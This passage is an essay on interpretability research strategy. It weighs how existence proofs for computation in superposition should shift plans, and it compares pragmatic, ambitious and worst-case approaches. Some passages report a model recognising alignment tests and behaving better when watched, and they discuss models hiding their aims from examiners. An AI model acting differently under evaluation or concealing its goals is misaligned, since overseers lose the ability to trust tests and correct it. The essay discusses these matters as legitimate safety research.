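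Suppose the chance that a mechanism is used, given that it is possible, is u = 0.3. If the mechanism had seemed unlikely to be possible (q = 0.2), the proof raises the chance of use from 0.06 to 0.30. If nearly everyone already expected it to be possible (q = 0.95), the proof raises the chance only from 0.285 to 0.30. A proof that confirms what everyone expected is therefore little reason to change plans, even if it was very hard to find.

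Lucius Bushnaq's reaction to the first work on computation in superposition is a real case of a low q. He had publicly criticized the whole idea of superposition. Earlier work had mostly shown that a layer can store and retrieve many sparse features, and he thought a description with no more variables than the layer has dimensions accounted for that just as well. His view implied that general computation on the extra features was close to impossible. In 2024, he wrote that the framework by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni had changed his mind a lot. He now tentatively expected algorithms for such computation to exist, unless the idea failed once people studied how errors build up.

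Bushnaq didn't give probabilities. If "close to impossible" meant q = 0.05, and the open question about errors left him at q = 0.7 after the proof, his estimated chance of use rose 14-fold, from 0.015 to 0.21 (again with u = 0.3). A reader who had started at q = 0.7 would have had much less reason to change plans. Bushnaq later doubted that current models come close to the theoretical limit on circuits. The original proof had no bearing on that doubt, because it concerns what networks actually do.

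### Proofs that hold only in a limit

An asymptotic proof also leaves open whether the mechanism works in a layer of realistic size. Let a be the chance that it works in very wide networks, and r the chance that, if so, it also works at realistic size. If we assume that a mechanism that fails in the limit also fails at realistic sizes, the chance of use before the proof is a × r × u. The proof raises a to 1.

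With a = 0.2, r = 0.4 and u = 0.3, a proof raises the chance of use from 0.024 to 0.12. A working example at a realistic size would then raise it to 0.30. When r is smaller than a, the working example raises the chance by a larger factor than the proof does. For the new matrix multiplication algorithm, r was practically zero. For circuits in superposition, r also looks low at a width of 1,000, judging by the hand-built rotation network.

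The simplifying assumption can fail, as it does for tracking shuffled cups, so an impossibility proof that holds only in a limit may have very little bearing on the sizes used in practice.

Some theorists have a general reason to expect a high r. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common belief, which it calls the discretization hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a computer simulation on a grid approximates a continuous fluid. Nobody has proved the hypothesis or made it precise, and it would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that networks couldn't get any other way.

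The hypothesis fits µP, where the best learning rate stabilizes as networks get wider. It is less helpful for superposition, because an infinitely wide network with a fixed number of features has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Theorists have to increase the number of features with the width, and Simon and colleagues note that when two sizes grow together, the result can depend on their ratio. So r for a real layer depends on how many features it has per neuron and how many are active at once, and both are hard to measure.

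### What theorists choose to publish

Theorists publish the mechanisms they manage to construct. This selection doesn't weaken a valid proof, but it can mislead readers about mechanisms that nobody has constructed yet. Suppose theorists try to construct 20 mechanisms, succeed with five and publish only those. A reader might conclude that networks can do almost anything, when only 25% of the attempts succeeded.

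Selection also affects u. Let c be the chance that theorists would have constructed a mechanism if trained networks use it, and d the chance if it is possible but unused. Learning that a construction exists multiplies the odds of use by c/d. With u = 0.3, the odds before this update are 3 to 7.

- If networks tend to use messy mechanisms that people find hard to write down, c/d might be ½. The chance of use falls to 0.18.
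- If theorists measured something in trained networks and then built a mechanism to explain it, c/d might be 2. The chance rises to 0.46.

The ratios are invented, but they show why a theorem deserves more weight if data suggested the mechanism before the proof.

OpenAI's AI-generated proofs about matrix multiplication and linear programming suggest that proofs are getting easier to produce. If AI systems also start to produce network constructions in large numbers, many more constructions will describe mechanisms that no trained network uses. A new construction will then be weaker evidence about trained networks, unless testing gets easier too.

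### Keeping or redesigning a tool

A higher chance that a network uses the mechanism matters only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a team's interpretability tool assumes the mechanism is absent, and the team could redesign it to handle the mechanism. The numbers below measure how useful the current and redesigned tools would be.

| Tool | Mechanism absent | Mechanism present |
|---|---|---|
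| Present tool | 100 | 30 |
| Redesigned tool | 60 | 80 |

If p is the chance that the mechanism is present, the current tool is worth 100 − 70p on average and the redesigned one 60 + 20p. These are equal when 90p = 40, so switching is better only if p is above about 0.44. The proof raised p from 0.06 to 0.30, which is still below that threshold, so the team should keep its current tool.

The proof does change how much effort the team should put into finding out whether the mechanism is present. A perfect test would let the team pick the better tool every time, for an average value of 100(1 − p) + 80p.

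| | Before the proof (p = 0.06) | After the proof (p = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Present tool | 95.8 | 79 |
| Redesigned tool | 61.2 | 66 |
| Better tool, chosen after a perfect test | 98.8 | 94 |
| Value of the test | 3 | 15 |

A test that costs 10 is a waste before the proof and a good buy after it.

The contrast is sharper for a realistic test. Suppose the test detects the mechanism in 80% of the cases where it is present and gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where it is absent. Before the proof, a positive result would raise p only to 0.34. The team would keep its tool whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. After the proof, a positive result raises p to 0.77 and the team would switch, so the test is worth about 9.

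A surprising proof often justifies running experiments, even when it doesn't justify rebuilding tools. Much of the work that followed the first constructions for computation in superposition consisted of such experiments.

### Where the example breaks down

The example leaves out the effort of running the test. A study that takes several researchers a year could easily be more work than it is worth, especially if the network changes in the meantime. Tests that take little work and could rule a mechanism out should usually come first.

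It also assumes that the team can wait for the result. If redesigning the tool takes years, the team might want to start before it knows the answer. Suppose early preparation takes 5 units of effort and has a benefit of 30 units if the mechanism turns out to be present. Preparation is then worthwhile when p is above 1/6, so the proof justifies some preparation even though it doesn't justify switching.

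The answer changes more when missing the mechanism would cause severe harm. Suppose the present tool's value would be −1,000, rather than 30, if the mechanism exists. The tool is then worth 100 − 1,100p on average, and the team should switch as soon as p exceeds 0.036. If p was already 0.06 before the proof, the team should have switched then. This reasoning is easy to abuse, because someone can always imagine another disaster with a chance of a few percent, and no tool can guard against them all. It works only if the redesigned tool would catch the mechanism.

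Trained networks often mix mechanisms, as the hybrid network for athletes' names did. The team can then replace p with the share of the network's behaviour it expects the mechanism to produce, if each tool's value changes in proportion to that share. This replacement doesn't work if a small share can cause most of the harm.

### More theory

The example also assumes that each tool's value is fixed, but a construction might show researchers how to build a better tool. In *Two shovel-ready theory projects in interpretability*, Bushnaq gives roughly this reason for doing more theory. He hopes that, if language models compute in superposition, theory will help researchers separate the shared weights into individual circuits, and perhaps understand how circuits develop during training.

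Both of Bushnaq's projects extend the October 2024 construction that packs many small circuits into one large network. One would add attention, with attention heads taking the role of neurons. He spent about two working days on this and found no notable barrier, but stopped because the calculations were longer than he had hoped.

The other is to find better error formulas for networks of ordinary width. The construction connects a circuit to each possible set of neurons with probability m log(M)/M, where M is the width of the large network and m is the number of neurons the circuit needs per layer. Bushnaq says the factor log(M) was fairly arbitrary and made the proof easier. At a width of 4,096, it gives each circuit about eight copies. The number of copies affects how many circuits fit, so an arbitrary choice makes the predicted capacity unreliable. He suggests working on the combinatorics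 directly. If that fails, someone could measure small networks at several widths, guess a formula from the curves and try to prove it.

Including attention would raise q for language models, and the error formulas would improve the estimate of r. Neither project would provide much information about u. Bushnaq adds that it would be very valuable to train networks to compute in superposition instead of setting their weights by hand.

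The kind of theory Simon and colleagues want would address u. They describe deep learning theory as moving from a mathematical study of what is possible towards a science that predicts what networks do. Their proposed "learning mechanics" would study training and make falsifiable numerical predictions, mostly about coarse quantities and typical cases.

They think it could help interpretability in two ways. It could explain why training produces some mechanisms and not others. It could also establish when the field's usual assumptions hold, including the assumptions that features are directions, that circuits occupy identifiable parts of a network, and that only a few are relevant to any one input.

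Sceptics object that researchers have looked for such a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that there is now far more to measure, that far more people are working on it, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop. Sceptics also object that language models are too complicated. Simon and colleagues answer that theories of small parts can be useful without a theory of the whole. Good examples are µP and the use of tangent kernels to trace outputs back to training data. But these successes concern learning rates and training examples, so they are only modest evidence that theory will soon predict mechanisms.

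Learning mechanics also fits awkwardly with work on superposition. Simon and colleagues expect it to break down for many small or handcrafted networks, and nearly all the detailed knowledge of computation in superposition comes from such networks.

### The pragmatic position

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its projects now aim at a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI. The team measures progress with a proxy task that it can test on today's models, where success would be real evidence of progress towards the goal.

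Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested, and subtracting it raised the rate to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of direction, stresses how crude the method was. The method took the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. More sophisticated methods, including sparse autoencoders, did no better.

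The team's experience with sparse autoencoders supported the same conclusion. It spent about six months trying to lower reconstruction error without knowing how low the error had to be for the tool to be useful. During that time, it didn't know any of the four payoffs in the decision example's table. It learned far more once it tried the tool on practical tasks.

A new existence proof wouldn't count as progress by this standard, but a prediction from it could. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a proxy task can be as simple as predicting that a certain intervention will have a certain effect. The team holds work on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard because these models' quirks may not carry over to frontier models. For exploratory work, it aims for a good signal within two weeks and recommends extending the deadline at most once if no proxy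 task has turned up.

A strict two-week limit would probably have ended the study of computation in superposition, which took about two years to get from the first framework to trained networks with similar codes. But the team allows more time in areas where feedback is slow, and it lists computational superposition among the topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures. That makes the topic a reasonable choice for people who expect future AI to differ greatly from today's. A pragmatist could still object that this research has not yet produced a tool that is clearly better at a safety task.

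Success on a proxy task is also limited evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the problem of rival circuits among the common gaps between claims and evidence in interpretability. Similarly, the steering experiment showed that a direction was useful, but not how the model recognises tests. This hardly matters for repairing an evaluation, but it matters a lot for knowing whether the repair will work on the next model.

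One commenter on the post objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The team concedes that the most important insights may come from undirected research, but argues that many interpretability researchers already prefer such work because they enjoy it, so an additional researcher should probably do something more practical.

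### The ambitious reply

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defended the goal of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, but together they can mislead. A proper debugger quickly reveals wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Understanding would be most valuable when outward behaviour can't distinguish between hypotheses, for example if a model is hiding its aims.

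Gao also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when it will stop working.

Gao argues that, contrary to the usual complaint, there are good measures of progress towards full understanding, and that researchers are nowhere near the top scores. One measure is how well a model still performs when a feature's real activations are replaced with those predicted from its written explanation. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures available, so researchers have to start with less strict ones.

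In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and the explanation left out the ordinary neurons. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, as Gao partly acknowledges, because the team trained new models to have sparse connections instead of explaining an existing one. If ordinary models share neurons between many computations, their circuits may not look like those in the sparse models.

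A commenter argued that people can't fully understand a model, because it contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind and answering even one question requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter still wanted ambitious work to be part of the overall mix of research. Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible but thinks the benefit would be large enough to justify the risk. A 5% chance of a result worth 1,000 is as good on average as a 50% chance of one worth 100. They disagree mostly about whether the chance of the larger result is 5% or close to zero.

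Another commenter gave a reason to think that pragmatic methods are limited. If developers use an internal signal to decide which models or training methods to keep, they tend to select for models in which the signal no longer reveals the problem. A deeper understanding might let them fix the cause instead. On this view, an approach is "promising" if it could produce results with ten years of effort and a lot of AI labour, rather than in two weeks.

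### Preparing for dangers nobody has proved

Some safety researchers argue for studying possibilities well before there is strong evidence for them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, admits that the case for expecting AI systems to deceive people or seek power rested on "vague theoretical arguments" that only some people find compelling. He still wants researchers to look inside models before such behaviour appears in the real world. A deceptive system would try to behave well under observation, so the lack of outward evidence is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary fault.

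The argument also depends on lead time. Amodei expected reliable "brain scans" of AI models within 5 to 10 years, but thought extremely capable systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates were right, researchers who waited for proof of danger would start too late.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that people predicted evaluation awareness for many years, but that there were only minor signs of it before 2025. This is a reason to take theoretical predictions seriously. It is a weaker reason to build elaborate tools in advance, because the method that worked was simple and researchers could test it only once a model showed the behaviour.

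A more demanding approach is to design safety methods for the worst case. A method then fails if someone can describe a consistent way for it to lead to disaster, regardless of u. Researchers can work quickly this way because it is often easier to think of a failure than to measure how common it is, but the standard may be impossible to meet.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the AI alignment theory group ARC, describes an agenda of this type. ARC wants to use a network's weights to estimate its chance of catastrophic failure, without waiting for an example, and then train the network to lower that chance. Sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model fails on one in a million requests, a million random requests have a 37% chance of containing no failure.

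A conjecture about what is possible has already shaped this agenda. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights could hide its workings in this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. This plan is sensible even without evidence that ordinary training scrambles networks, because the method is meant to work in the worst case.

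The plan is far from complete. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling at estimating the average output of simple networks with random weights. But ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of the structure that training adds, and the researcher writes that continued failure to do so would be a serious warning sign.

### How much effort each position implies

None of these people says how much interpretability research should follow their approach. Google DeepMind's team comes closest. It wants more pragmatic work "on the margin", with reverse engineering as one bet among many, and agrees that some fraction of the field should do curiosity-driven science. Bushnaq recommends particular projects, and Simon and colleagues want the theory and interpretability communities to work together. Gao doesn't want the field to abandon ambitious work, and Amodei asks AI companies to put more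 resources into interpretability as a whole.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, combines several of these views. He would judge a model's near-term risks by large-scale adversarial testing of its behaviour, while investing seriously in interpretability over the long term for when those tests start to fail. He also urges deeper theoretical work and warns against dismissing whole areas, since neural networks and information theory were once unfashionable too. Those examples are weak evidence, because people remember the neglected fields that succeeded and forget the others.

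Barez and colleagues expect pragmatic work to have short-term impact and ambitious work to have long-term impact, but they consider ambitious work more robust if models try to deceive their examiners. They call dividing resources between the two an open challenge and don't propose a split.

Much of the apparent disagreement could be about how the field divides its effort now, rather than how it should. Someone who thinks a tenth of the field should work on theory will ask for less theory if the current share is a fifth, and more if it is a twentieth. Google DeepMind's team says it finds it hard to tell how crowded ambitious reverse engineering is. Without a count, researchers who want the same division of effort might still disagree about whether the field needs more theory or more pragmatism.
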